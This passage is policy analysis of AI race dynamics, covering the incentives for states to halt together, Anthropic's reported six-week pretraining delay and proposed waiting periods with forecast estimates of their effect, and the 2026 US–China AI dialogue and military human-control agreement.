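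The gain from holding back may not stay at 1 either. Suppose each state that races has an independent 10% chance of causing a disaster that hits all ten. If all of them race, the chance of at least one disaster is 65%, and a single state that stops lowers it only to 61%. If the other nine have already stopped, the last state lowers it from 10% to zero by stopping. Stopping is therefore worth about two and a half times as much to the last state as to the first. This favours an agreement, because even an ambitious state has more reason to join once nearly all the others have.

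An AI agreement doesn't have to wait for cheap safety if states are mostly afraid of each other and can check what the others are doing. Inspection then matters more than cost, because a state that can't see whether its rival has stopped will assume that it hasn't. If states mostly want to win, cheaper safeguards won't be enough, and a treaty needs something like the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions to make racing less attractive. Governments say in public that they are afraid, but their rivals can't easily tell whether that is true.

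### A company that slowed down alone

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of building its next model, by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical employees from teams that advance the frontier to other work, including alignment (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*).

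*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as calling a six-week pause "very substantial", because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic was three months ahead, it gave up half its lead.

Lifland estimates that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic delayed one training run but continued its research. Its staff can keep testing ideas on existing models, and they will use what they learn when the run begins.

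Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making AI more capable. Amodei suggests that the law should require a wait of 60 to 90 days at first. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, put both lengths into the AI Futures Project's model of how AI could speed up its own development.

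| Measure | Modelled delay according to Lifland | Delay to superintelligence according to Gould and Bostock |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one training run | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities | – |
| 14-day wait for every new model | about 2 weeks to full automation of AI research | 37 days |
| 60-day wait (60–90 days for Lifland) | about 2 months to full automation of AI research | 126 days |

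The waiting periods have a larger effect because they apply to each new model, so the delays add up. The delays are still short, since researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but Gould and Bostock conclude that his proposals wouldn't add that much time. All these figures come from one forecasting model, so their agreement isn't evidence that they are right.

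Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the offer hopelessly small. He compares the race to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Anthropic's plan to slowing to 85.

Roger Dearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, explains why a worried company might not stop completely. Suppose it believes things have an 80% chance of going well if it builds the technology quickly and a 60% chance if a competitor does. By its own estimate, stopping while the competitor continues would lower the chance from 80% to 60%.

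His example leaves out the possibility that others would follow if the company stopped. If a general halt would raise the chance of a good outcome to 95%, the company should stop whenever it thinks that doing so is at least 57% likely to bring one about. Few people would put the odds that high for a single company. A government that could offer China a verified halt in return might reasonably put them that high, which is a reason to ask more of states than of firms. The example also depends on the company trusting itself more than its competitors, and a competitor that feels the same way will also keep going.

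Anthropic's delay shows that a developer will give something up for safety before safety is cheap, and without a treaty. The size of the delay is consistent with models of states acting alone, which predict real but modest efforts. Unverified restraint also requires a lot of trust. Another commenter wondered whether Anthropic had simply finished one round of training and was due for a break before the next, and outsiders have no good way to find out. The inspectors Anthropic has started to admit could eventually answer such questions.

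### What the United States and China have agreed

The United States and China have begun to cooperate without waiting for safe AI to become cheap, but they have not agreed to limit what either can build. In September 2026 they agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). They also planned a channel to warn each other of serious incidents involving their models. By mid-November, neither had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

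When Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for coordinating on safety and keeping AI under human control. Trump opposed global rules that might constrain the technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

They did agree that a human should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, called this one of the main achievements of the trip and said it had "nothing to do with competition" between the two countries. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) also reports that in the same week the United States tightened its limits on the advanced chips that Chinese companies can buy or rent abroad.

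Bessent's remark helps to explain why this agreement was possible. Neither army wants to hand a decision about war to a machine, so each gives up very little by promising not to, whatever the other does. Limits on training next-generation models would directly affect competition. Cheaper safeguards could make those limits easier to accept at home, but Bessent also said that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. A government that sees its lead as a safety measure will consider a treaty that narrows it a risk, even if the safeguards are free.
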